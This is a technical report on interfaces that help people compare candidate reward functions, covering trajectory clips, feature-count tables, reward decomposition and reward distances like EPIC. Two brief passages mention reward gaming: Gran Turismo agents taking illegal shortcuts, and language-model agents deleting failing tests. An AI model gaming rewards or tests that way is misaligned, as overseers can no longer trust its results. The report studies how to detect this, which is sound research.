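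These figures are for learning agents, so they don't measure how many examples a person needs. A person might spot the problem from a single maze, but only if the interface displays that maze. It therefore makes sense to show two labelled groups of environments, one chosen to reveal differences between the candidate reward functions and one drawn at random from expected use. Any average the interface reports should include only the random group.

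### One verdict per environment or one overall

With several environments on display, the interface can collect a verdict on each or one verdict on all of them. The closest evidence comes from Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, who studied people writing reward functions instead of choosing between them. Participants moved sliders until the robot followed a target route. In the joint condition, they had to find one setting that worked on all the maps. In the independent condition, they found a separate setting for each map, and a program combined these into one posterior by inverse reward design.

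Thirty people did this with five grid maps, and 60 did it with a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Averaged over the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it much easier. Part of the benefit might have come from the program's inference rather than the separate designs, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the joint designs. This helped, but the separate designs still had lower regret.

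They then ran three more studies with 80 people each to see when the advantage holds. Overall, the advantage was smaller, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It was greatest when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which few reward functions produced the target route took longer to solve, but they led to lower regret afterwards because they narrowed down the true reward more.

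Participants in all these studies could see the route they had to produce, so they never had to decide what they wanted. Much of the difficulty of joint design comes from changes that fix one map but break another, which doesn't happen when people choose between finished candidates. The time saved may therefore not carry over to an interface for comparing finished candidates.

Another reason to ask about each environment is that an overall verdict hides disagreements between them. Take A and the reward with a penalty of 5 again, and someone whose true penalty is 2 and who never makes mistakes. They prefer the other reward on map 1, by 2, and A on map 2, by 4. These two answers put the penalty between 1.5 and 4. If the person gives one overall verdict instead, they compare a total true return of −24 for A with −26 for the other reward, and pick A. This shows only that the penalty is below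 14/6, or about 2.3. The upper limit is tighter, but there is no lower limit, so A itself remains a possible true reward even though it gets map 1 wrong.

An overall verdict also depends on how often the person thinks each environment occurs. If they expect the robot to meet map 1 three times as often as map 2, the totals become −52 for A and −50 for the other reward, and their choice flips. A program that doesn't account for this assumption will wrongly infer a stronger dislike of grass. Separate verdicts are usually better for learning about the true reward. An overall verdict is more suitable at the end, when someone has to pick one reward function to use, and the interface should then state how common each environment is.

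### Batches of environments

The batch extension of active inverse reward design showed each query of five reward functions on several 12×12 grid maps. It took a separate answer for each map and updated the posterior after every answer. The agent's performance was close to the best possible after about 30 updates. With a single map, it took about 50 queries to come close and never quite reached the best possible, because one map doesn't contain enough information about the true reward.

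The query counts don't measure human effort. One query shown on ten maps needs ten answers, and the person has to look at up to 50 trajectories to give them. With batches of ten maps, one or two queries were sometimes enough, but that still means as many as 20 answers. Each new map also takes time to understand, whereas someone answering 50 questions about the same map soon knows it well. The experiments used simulated answers, so they didn't capture any of this effort. They do support the conclusion that an answer about a new map tends to be more useful than another answer about an old one.

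In a further test, some features were missing from the early batches and appeared only in later ones. The program needed about 40 updates in total, with just two queries per batch. It could learn about the new features because the person kept answering questions after they appeared. In the single-environment method, the questions would already have stopped. (Until the person has judged a new feature, a risk-averse planner can steer clear of it.)

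### Features that are absent from every environment

If no displayed environment contains a flower bed, every trajectory has a flower-bed count of zero. Changing the weight on that count from −100 to +100 then doesn't change any return, so both weights fit every answer the person could give, however many questions they answer about the same maps.

A feature can also be present but impossible to judge because its count is the same in the trajectories being compared. If both routes cross the same flower bed, its weight adds the same amount to both returns and cancels out. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if a second environment allows differences in feature counts that no combination of differences from the first can reproduce, even unlimited feedback in the first environment leaves the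 reward ambiguous.

The running example shows this if the step weight is also unknown. On map 1, the short route has 6 fewer steps and 4 more grass cells than the long one. Under the true reward, with weights of −1 and −2, its return relative to the long route is 6 − 8 = −2. A reward with a step weight of 0 and a grass weight of −0.5 gives the same difference, 0 − 2 = −2, so no number of questions about these two routes could distinguish the two rewards. On map 2, the short route has 8 fewer steps and 2 more grass cells, so the difference is 8 − 4 = 4 under the true reward and 0 − 1 = −1 under the other. The robot therefore takes the short route under the true reward and the long route under the other.

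The idea of having a learner pick several environments to remove this kind of ambiguity goes back at least to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze that has three goal squares. An expert always walks to the nearest one, so the learner can discover the other two by changing the walls, but not by watching the same maze repeatedly.

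Larian and colleagues turned their result into a method for picking a small set of environments. The method lists the distinct constraints on the reward that feedback in the available environments could provide, then repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new ones. In tests on small grids, some with lava, rewards learned this way had zero or nearly zero regret on new maps, while rewards learned from the same number of randomly chosen questions did worse. In the lava task, randomly drawn pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many of the comparisons gave no information about lava, the most important feature.

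The method assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward and never errs, so an interface can't use it directly. A simpler check requires neither assumption. Before the session starts, the program can compare the feature counts of the trajectories it plans to show and list every feature whose count never differs. The designer can then add an environment where the count does differ, or mark that feature's weight as unknown.

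Sometimes a person notices during the session that a feature is missing from the list. In He and Dragan's method, the feature is then added and the posterior is recalculated from all the earlier answers. If the earlier maps had flower beds and the routes differed in how many they crossed, those answers now carry information about the new weight. If the maps had none, the program has no earlier answers to use and can ask about flower beds only after someone adds a map that has them.

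## Showing trajectories so that people can compare them

People can miss differences in how two candidates behave on a map. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved cans into bins, and then talked through their choices. One participant had missed a small collision between a can and the table. Another had decided that the robot must never knock a can over, but changed his priorities after seeing it pick up a fallen can. A good display should therefore make details hard to overlook and give people an early idea of the range of behaviour.

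### Overlaid paths, paired videos and equal starts

On map 1, the simplest display draws both routes on one picture in different colours. The person can see where the routes separate and count the grass cells without remembering anything. An overlay suits tasks where only the path matters, because it doesn't show timing, such as whether the robot stopped to let someone pass. Two overlaid robot arms would also hide each other. Side-by-side videos show timing and posture, but the viewer has to look back and forth and will miss things. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) put both agents in the same video, marking one with a red rectangle and the other with a black one. This works for cars on a road because they take up little of the picture.

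Both runs should start from the same state and have the same random events, so that any difference comes from the reward function. For agents built on language models, the starting state includes the task and the tools. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) compares each trained model with its untrained version on the same tasks, with the same tools and text-generation settings, to isolate the effect of training.

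A shared play button keeps the two videos in sync, which makes differences in speed obvious. But once one robot falls behind, the videos show unrelated moments. On map 1, the robot following A reaches the goal at step 6, when the robot following B is only halfway. Lining the videos up by an event is better for comparing how the two robots handle it. Lyu and colleagues' interface has one button that plays the videos together and others that replay a shared moment, such as picking up the can, in both videos at once.

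### Several runs and hidden labels

If outcomes vary, a single run can mislead. Suppose wind blows the robot into a flower bed on one run in ten. Ten runs have a 65% chance of showing this at least once, and it takes 22 runs to reach 90%. Watching 22 videos of each candidate is tedious, but 22 faint lines on a map are easy to take in. The display should also give the count, such as "2 of 22 runs", because one dramatic line attracts more attention than its frequency deserves.

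Labels can influence the choice too. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) removed the score from its video clips of a game so that participants would judge the play itself. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) hid the rewards that its program predicted for each behaviour, for the same reason. *HIGHLIGHTS* also randomised which agent appeared on the left.

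Whether to hide the weights depends on what the person is doing. Someone tuning a reward function needs to see them. But if the program uses the person's answers to update a posterior, visible weights can distort those answers. A person who thinks a weight of 3 sounds about right for grass may pick B without looking at the route, and the program will treat that choice as a judgement of the route. It is safer to show the behaviour under neutral names, record the answer and then reveal the weights.

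### Clips of important moments

The runs on map 1 take at most 12 steps, so the interface can show them whole. For an agent that drives for hours, this is impractical. Much of the recording would be dull, and Amir and Amir point out that people may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. Their program, HIGHLIGHTS, therefore picks out the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It defines the importance of a state s as

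I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the two routes on map 1 part at the start and the robot has no other options there, the start has an importance of 12 − 10 = 2 under A and 18 − 12 = 6 under B.

The program runs 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important states, each in a clip of 40 steps. A variant also avoids repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replacing the old one only if the new one is more important.

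Amir and Amir tested the clips on Ms. Pac-Man, with three agents that had trained for different lengths of time and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched clips of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the run, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the variant.

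Clips from the start of the run were especially misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest. The strongest agent seemed to take more risks early on, and participants thought this would end its game. An interface that plays a run until the viewer gets bored has the same problem, because the viewer sees only the start. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. In one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

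These agents differed in how long they had trained. The importance formula has a more serious weakness when people compare reward functions, because it uses the agent's own estimate of what matters. If a reward function gives flower beds a weight of zero, crossing one does not lower the agent's reward. The moment when the agent decides to cross may then have almost no importance, and the program will leave it out, even though this is the kind of moment the person would most want to see. Amir and Amir note that a poor agent may not identify the states people care about, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. An interface with a posterior over reward functions could instead calculate importance under a range of plausible true rewards.

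### Clips where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir noticed another problem. If the program summarises each agent separately, both summaries may show the same critical moments, in which two competent agents do the same thing. If the summaries show different moments, the viewer can't tell what the other agent would have done. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states where the two agents choose different actions:

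1. The program runs one agent, the leader, and checks at every step what the other agent would do.
2. When the two actions differ, it lets the other agent act for a few steps (5 in the game Frogger, 10 in motorway driving) and records where it goes.
3. It goes back to the state where they parted and follows the leader until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, it ranks the disagreements and keeps five pairs of clips. It then repeats the whole process with the roles swapped.

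The roles have to be swapped because the leader decides which states the program reaches. When A leads on map 1, the program follows the long route to its end only if the clips are long enough.

Many disagreements, such as whether to overtake on the left or the right, don't matter. The program therefore ranks disagreements by the difference in value between the last states of the two clips. To calculate a state's value, it rescales each agent's estimates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two together. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also collects the states that two agents reach a fixed number of steps after a disagreement.

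But this ranking can fail for rewards like A and B. With clips of 12 steps on map 1, both robots finish at the goal, so the difference is zero and the disagreement goes to the bottom of the list. The four cells of grass don't affect the ranking because the robot crossed them on the way to the goal. A better score would be the average difference in return under the plausible true rewards. If A and B are equally likely, that is (2 + 6) / 2 = 4, so the clip stays in.

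In a 74-person study, participants picked the better of two Frogger agents significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, for all three pairs. Viewers of the HIGHLIGHTS clips often rejected the best agent as indecisive, probably because of a single clip in which its frog hopped about between logs.

A second study, with 45 people, is more relevant here because its agents had trained under different reward functions. All three cars earned reward for avoiding collisions. One also earned it for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for distance from all nearby vehicles, and the third for speed and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which car in a pair showed a trait more strongly. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS on one of the two pairs tested, but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed the distance-keeping car only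 in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly. In some of the DISAGREEMENTS clips, the clear-lane car drove fast on an empty road, which made it look less careful about distance. The evidence for disagreement clips is therefore strong when one agent is more skilled, but weak for comparing agents with different reward functions.

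### How selected clips distort frequency

Both methods deliberately pick unusual moments, so, like a display of edge cases alone, they mislead viewers about how often such moments occur. If 5 of every 100 journeys are like map 1 and the rest are like map 2, a summary of disagreements between A and B contains only journeys like map 1, and someone who watches five clips sees the candidates differ in all of them.

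Amir and Amir recommend telling users how likely each situation is, because their participants sometimes based a choice on a single event. The program can calculate these likelihoods from the simulations it has already run. A caption might read "the candidates behave differently on 5 of 100 journeys", with a few random clips alongside to illustrate the other 95. The caption matters more for disagreement clips, because viewers can't tell how much agreement the program left out.

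### A map of behaviours

Clips help when there are two candidates. With hundreds, the person first needs an overview. Interactive Reward Tuning, the visual tool built by Shi and colleagues, creates one as follows:

1. It trains a single policy that accepts reward weights as an input, then samples many sets of weights and records a trajectory for each.
2. It measures how different every pair of trajectories is.
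3. It places the trajectories as points on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
4. The user selects a group of points. The tool shows the range of weights behind them, sample videos, and charts of how the agent's measurements and rewards change over time.
5. The user narrows the search to promising weights, and the tool samples again.

To measure the differences in step 2, the tool uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to fit the other before comparing them. Suppose one robot passes through cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and another waits a step first, passing through 1, 1, 2, 3, 4. A step-by-step comparison puts them one cell apart for most of the run. Time warping matches the first robot's cell 1 to the second robot's first two steps, so the distance is zero. This is sensible if the delay is irrelevant, but if the person cares about waiting, the map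 still puts both robots in the same spot. For the map in step 3, the tool uses t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep close neighbours together.

The charts save the user from watching every video. They show a band that covers the values of all the selected runs at each moment. If the band is narrow, the runs are alike and a few videos probably represent the group. If it is wide, the user needs to look at the group more closely.

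Shi and colleagues demonstrated the tool by getting a simulated two-legged walker to do the splits. The reward had four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The map showed two clusters. In the larger one, which had high weights on straightness, the walker kept its body straight and fell over. In the smaller one, it tried to do the splits but sometimes tipped over or bent its legs. The user filtered out runs that ended with the torso on the ground or the legs bent, then looked through the few left.

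Shi and colleagues ran the evaluation with a simulated user instead of people, and with 200 random points on a plane instead of walkers. Each point stood for a behaviour, and they picked one as the target. The simulated user repeatedly chose the better of two clusters until one point remained. Utility was 1 minus the distance from that point to the target.

| Method, after 15 queries | Utility, noisy user | Utility, Boltzmann user |
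|---|---|---|
| Interactive Reward Tuning | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Clustering | 0.934 | 0.919 |
| Ranking | 0.932 | 0.914 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.929 | 0.904 |

The noisy user misjudges utilities by a random amount. The Boltzmann user chooses by the same kind of exponential formula as in inverse reward design. With either user, the test favours the map, because it assumes that points close together have similar utility. It also counts a choice between two clusters as one query, like a choice between two single behaviours, although the first clusters may contain about 100 behaviours each. The results support this way of searching if the map is accurate and people can judge a cluster at a glance, but they don't show that people can do this.

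### Comparing whole groups

Interactive Groupwise Comparison, by Kompatscher and colleagues, builds on that tool and includes a trial with people. Its purpose is slightly different, in that the program trains a reward model on the user's comparisons of groups of behaviours, so nobody writes candidate reward functions.

Kompatscher and colleagues replaced the scatter of points with a hierarchy. Users of a t-SNE map have to draw a line around each group themselves, whereas hierarchical clustering provides the groups, from pairs of near-identical behaviours to broad families. In ten test cases, the true rewards within a group varied significantly less with this method than with groups formed on a t-SNE map. The interface draws the hierarchy as concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and the segments further out are larger and larger groups. Clicking on a segment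 opens its videos, and the user can remove a video that doesn't belong or move it to the other group.

Coloured lines across the middle connect behaviours that the user has already compared. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons. Priority goes to pairs of groups that three reward models disagree about, with little disagreement inside each group and similar numbers of behaviours in both. Users need to vary their comparisons, because if they only report that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. They also have to report less obvious preferences, such as crawling forward over lying still.

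When the user prefers one group to another, the program records several preferences between individual behaviours. For groups of 8 and 6, it samples 8 of the 48 possible pairs. Recording all 48 often left the trained agent stuck with mediocre behaviour. Even 8 pairs would be too many for the posterior used earlier. Suppose the user prefers a group of eight long-route runs on map 1 to a group of eight short-route runs. Counting this as one answer, with β = 0.5, raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.78. Counting it as eight independent answers raises the probability above 0.9999, although the person made only one judgement.

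The main result, a 69.34% higher return than with pairwise comparison, comes from simulated users on six tasks. These users chose which groups to compare using the true returns, which real people can't see. They also gave more preferences, an average of 690 compared with 400 for pairwise comparison. When Kompatscher and colleagues held the number of preferences equal, the method still had a higher average return, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). In that test, comparing groups without exploring the hierarchy did worse than pairwise comparison. Any advantage beyond the number of preferences therefore seems to come from letting users choose what to compare.

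In the trial with people, ten reinforcement learning experts taught a one-legged robot to hop to the right, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each interface.

| Ten experts | Pairwise | Interactive groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |

The experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the groupwise interface. Some increase is expected, because one click comparing two groups counts as several preferences. The lower error rate is more informative, since it suggests that people didn't become careless when judging groups. Seven of the ten experts trained a better robot with the groupwise interface, but the difference in returns was not statistically significant.

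The experts rated the groupwise interface as more useful and efficient, but harder to use. One expert who did very well with both interfaces called the groupwise one "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues advise showing fewer than about 200 behaviours per round and training users well. They also consider adding a preview of each group, because users learn nothing about the behaviour from the rings until they click on them.

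### Marking the moments that matter

FARPLS, an interface by Lyu and colleagues, shows the usual pair of videos and points out details that people miss. It finds moments such as collisions and the can's pick-up, release and highest point, and gives each one a button. Hovering over a button shows a still image, and clicking it replays the moment in a loop.

The interface also highlights unusual feature values. For each trajectory, the program finds the feature whose value is the most standard deviations from the average, |x − μ| / σ. It then plots the distribution of that feature over all the trajectories and marks both robots' values. This helps people judge whether a value is unusual. In the interviews, they couldn't tell whether a path was long because they didn't know how long paths usually were. However, an unusual feature may not be important, and both robots may be unusual in the same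 way.

FARPLS also groups trajectories, but by their features instead of their raw movements. It calculates time-warped distances separately for safety, efficiency and task quality, then averages them with weights that the designer can change. Features are a better basis for comparing reward functions than distances between positions, since two paths a cell apart may be on different sides of the edge of the grass. Early in the session, FARPLS shows pairs from different groups so that people see the range of behaviour before they decide what to look for.

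In the user study, 42 people each labelled 105 different pairs. Half the people used FARPLS and half used plain side-by-side videos. When ten of the pairs were repeated, people using FARPLS gave the same answer 89% of the time, compared with 79% in the other group. They took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds against 1,350, or about 16 seconds per pair against 12. They found it easier to establish criteria and did not report a significantly higher mental load. Neither group was significantly more confident than the other.

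People can be consistent without judging accurately. Someone who always rejects the robot with the more unusual value for a feature will be very consistent, whether or not they care about that feature. FARPLS also changed the order of the pairs and encouraged people or told them to rest, depending on their consistency. The study can't separate the effects of the ordering and messages from those of the replay buttons and charts. It is still good evidence for using them all together, especially where people have time to look carefully.

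### Transcripts of language-model agents

Summaries are now a standard way to explain agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists them among the four main approaches to explaining a whole policy and notes that they can be used to compare policies. But an agent built on a language model may produce a long transcript of text, commands and results instead of a path. Newer tools adapt the same display ideas to these transcripts.

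The replay view in *GlyphBench* (2026) lines up what the agent observed, its written reasoning, its action and the reward. *Transect* (2026) puts the results of several automatic checks of a transcript on a shared timeline. The system in *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) can sort millions of steps from agents' runs into a tree of clusters, much as Kompatscher and colleagues do with movements. Users can then ask how behaviour differs between models. For example, they could count how often each of two models trained under different rewards deletes a failing test, which selected clips can't show reliably. Dar warns that long blocks of code can distort the clusters and that old categories may not fit new behaviour.

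There is less evidence about whether such tools help people. In a study of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about transcripts in an average of 90 seconds with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. They scored only 50% with the dashboard, so it was a weak baseline.

A larger study, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for caution about written summaries. It analysed 6,400 transcripts from two training runs on the board game Diplomacy. One method had language models summarise the transcripts and propose how the agent's behaviour had changed. Another searched for recurring patterns in the text using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the proposals without knowing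 where they came from, and found 90% of those from the summaries helpful.

Yan and colleagues then checked whether each proposal helped a language model tell early transcripts from late ones. Only 3 of the 14 proposals from the summaries made a significant difference, compared with 26 of the 29 based on groups of text patterns. From their two user studies, they concluded that explanations that seem interesting and helpful may harm people's understanding.

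Neither this project nor the *AgentGUI* study asked people to choose between agents trained under different rewards. Until someone tests this, an interface for comparing such agents should link every summary to the passages it describes and show both agents' transcripts for the same task, so that people can check the claimed difference.

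## Reporting performance feature by feature

When one robot cuts across the grass and another goes round it, a table of feature counts shows how much grass the first one crossed, how much longer the detour took, and how often each happens over hundreds of runs. Side-by-side videos show the two routes but are a poor guide to these figures. Unlike a return, a count also means the same thing whichever reward function produced the behaviour.

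### Building the table

The program plans with each candidate in each environment, runs the resulting policy and adds up each feature along the way.

| Environment | Reward | Steps | Grass cells crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | A | 6 | 4 |
| Map 1 | B | 12 | 0 |
| Map 2 | A | 6 | 2 |
| Map 2 | B | 6 | 2 |

For map 1, the table reduces the choice to whether sparing four cells of grass is worth six extra steps, a question most people can answer. On map 2, A and B perform the same. The environments need separate rows because an average would hide the difference on map 1. If 95 of every 100 journeys are like map 2, A averages 6 steps and 2.1 grass cells, B averages 6.3 and 1.9, and the two look nearly interchangeable.

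Each column should use a unit people can picture, such as seconds, metres or cells, even if the planner discounts future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a grass cell ten steps ahead counts as only 0.35 of a cell in the return, but the robot still flattens the whole cell.

The table should also include features that none of the candidates reward or penalise. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* judged its racing agents by their finishing place and the time they spent touching other cars or off the course, each measured separately. Measuring time off the course was necessary because some agents gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. An agent that exceeded the limit for contact or time off the course counted as finishing last. Finishing places alone would not have shown that all 10 final agents stayed within the limits when a person gave feedback between rounds of reward design,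 whereas only 3 of 10 did when a language model gave it.

If outcomes vary, the table should show more than averages. Suppose it is windy on map 1 and the program runs each candidate 100 times. B's long route passes a flower bed, and in 10 of its runs the wind pushes the robot into it.

| Windy map 1, 100 runs | Steps, mean (range) | Grass cells, mean (range) | Flower-bed cells, mean (range) | Runs that touch the flower bed |
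|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (6–6) | 4 (4–4) | 0 (0–0) | 0 |
| B | 12.2 (12–14) | 0 (0–0) | 0.3 (0–3) | 10 |

The mean of 0.3 flower-bed cells per run doesn't describe any actual run. The robot usually misses the bed and occasionally crosses three cells of it, which only the last two columns show. The Gran Turismo evaluation ran 100 races per agent and kept the middle half by performance, to allow for the variable behaviour of the opponents. That is reasonable for estimating typical performance, but here it would remove all ten runs in which the robot crosses the bed.

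The counts also show whether a reward function produces the behaviour its weights suggest. In a separate experiment with Gran Turismo, Muslimani and colleagues learned a reward for aggressive driving from ranked examples. The learned reward gave overtaking a weight of 2.7, compared with 0.5 in the default reward, and had almost no penalty for collisions. The resulting agents collided more and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes despite the higher weight.

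### Multiplying counts by weights

Reward decomposition multiplies each feature's count by its weight to give that feature's contribution to the return. It is most useful for explaining why the planner chose one trajectory over another.

| Short route minus long route, map 1 | From steps | From grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| B | +6 | −12 | −6 |

The short route gains 6 under both rewards by saving steps. Its penalty for the grass is 4 under A and 12 under B, so the planner takes the short route under A but not under B.

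The comparison with the other route is essential. The robot took the detour under B only because of the penalty for grass, but decomposing the return of that route by itself gives −12 from steps and 0 from grass, which makes grass look irrelevant to the choice. A large contribution can be equally misleading. If both rewards also gave 100 for reaching the goal, that bonus would be by far the largest part of the return but would not affect the route, because the robot gets it either way.

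Decomposing performance by feature can show that a weight has a larger effect than its size suggests. One participant in the Lunar Lander study, discussed below, set a penalty of 0.1 for each step in which the main engine fires and a bonus of 10 for a safe landing. With these weights, firing the engine for 100 steps cancels the whole bonus.

A fixed weight can also be wrong because the importance of a feature depends on the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that may pass freely over a stove that is off, but should keep its distance when the stove is hot. The person's concern for safety is the same in both cases. A column for "seconds near the stove" adds harmless seconds to dangerous ones, so multiplying the total by a single weight doesn't measure what the person cares about.

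The simplest remedy is to split the column into time near a hot stove and time near a cold one. If the designer doesn't know which circumstances matter, the program can infer them from people's answers to questions. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues show people two states and ask which one better respects a single named feature, with "no difference" as an option. The program uses the answers to learn an adjusted version of the feature that takes the same value at any distance from a cold stove. With simulated users, their method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. Twelve people successfully used it to teach a robot their own preferences, which varied from person to person.

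### Why returns and weights are not comparable

On map 1, the robot following reward function A earns −10 as scored by A, and the robot following B earns −12 as scored by B. These totals don't show that A performs better, because each robot is scored by the reward function it follows, on that function's own scale. Changing the scale can change the totals a great deal without changing the best policy.

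One way to change them is to multiply every weight by the same positive number. Another is potential-based shaping, which designers use to help agents learn faster. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move from s to s′:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps on the quickest route from the robot's position to the goal, so it is −6 at the start of map 1 and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, each move towards the goal then earns an extra 1 and each move away loses 1. The short route has 6 moves towards the goal, and the long route has 9 towards it and 3 away. The robot earns an extra 6 on both routes, because the potentials in between cancel out, leaving only Φ(goal) − Φ(start).

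| Version of A on map 1 | Return of short route | Return of long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | −12 | 2 |
| All weights doubled | −20 | −24 | 4 |
| Shaped | −4 | −6 | 2 |

The robot takes the short route under all three. Someone comparing returns might think the shaped version was a great improvement. A decomposition would also show a new "progress" term worth +6, which looks important but is the same for both routes.

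The cancellation works here because both routes start and end in the same places. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that when the starting state varies, shaping can distort a comparison of returns by any amount. A time limit that stops runs in different places causes a similar problem.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy in a task that ends. B, for example, is A multiplied by 3 with 2 added per step, so an ordinary step earns 3 × (−1) + 2 = −1 and a step on grass earns 3 × (−2) + 2 = −4. Multiplying by 3 leaves the short route ahead, at −30 to −36. Adding 2 per step then adds 12 to the short route's total and 24 to the long one's, making them −18 and −12, so the long route becomes the better choice. In a task that never ended, the robot would collect the extra 2 at every step whatever it did,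 so the constant would not change the best policy.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Comparing the weights directly doesn't help. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a reward function and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies identically. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its negative, but the two rank all policies in opposite order.

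Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that avoids this, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It works in three steps:

1. The program collects a sample of possible moves, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. It converts both reward functions to a standard form by adjusting the reward for each move according to the average reward for leaving the two states involved. Any shaping cancels out.
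3. It calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over the sample. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC requires no planning or training, and it can detect differences between reward functions that don't show in the behaviour. On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that lead to the same route as long as every move succeeds. If the robot can slip, one of them makes it take a safer path along the edge to avoid falling off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions was 0.27.

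EPIC distances depend heavily on the sample of moves used to compute them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. Agents trained on Mirage performed very badly. Yet when the sample came from a randomly acting agent, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than the distances for two learned reward functions that produced good agents. The distance rose to 0.397 when the sample mixed random moves with an expert's.

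EPIC ignores scale, constant shifts and shaping, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as changes that preserve the best policy. In the running example, B is A multiplied by 3 plus a constant, so EPIC puts them at a distance of zero if the sample contains only moves made before the robot reaches the goal. But on map 1 the robot takes a different route under each. To detect the difference, the program has to treat the goal as a place where the robot stays for ever and earns nothing, and include the moves made there in the sample.

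Others have criticised EPIC itself. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's standardising step evaluates learned reward functions on moves unlike any in their training data, where their values may be wrong. Skalse and colleagues show that a small EPIC distance does not limit the worst-case regret as they define it. They propose a family of distances that do limit it, but these require knowing how the environment works.

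These distances can't be used to decide which candidate to choose. That would require each candidate's distance to the true reward, and someone who could write down the true reward wouldn't need to choose a candidate. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward functions learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups, though methods trained on the same flawed data could all make the same mistake. In an interface, EPIC is more useful for removing near-duplicates before anyone looks at the candidates.

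### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses a person's ranking of trajectories as the reference instead. This is the agreement score that helped practitioners in the two studies by Muslimani and colleagues mentioned at the beginning of the report. The program calculates it as follows:

1. A person ranks some trajectories, or just picks the better one in some of the possible pairs.
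2. The program calculates the return of each trajectory under the candidate reward function.
3. For each pair the person judged, it checks whether the trajectory they preferred has the higher return. P is the number of agreements and Q the number of disagreements. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only in return, and Y₀ those that tie only in the person's ranking.
4. The score is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

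A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means the reverse order. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q).

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. Of the six pairs that the four options form, five match the person's ranking and one doesn't, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. To correct the order, the designer would have to lower the return of a crash below −90.

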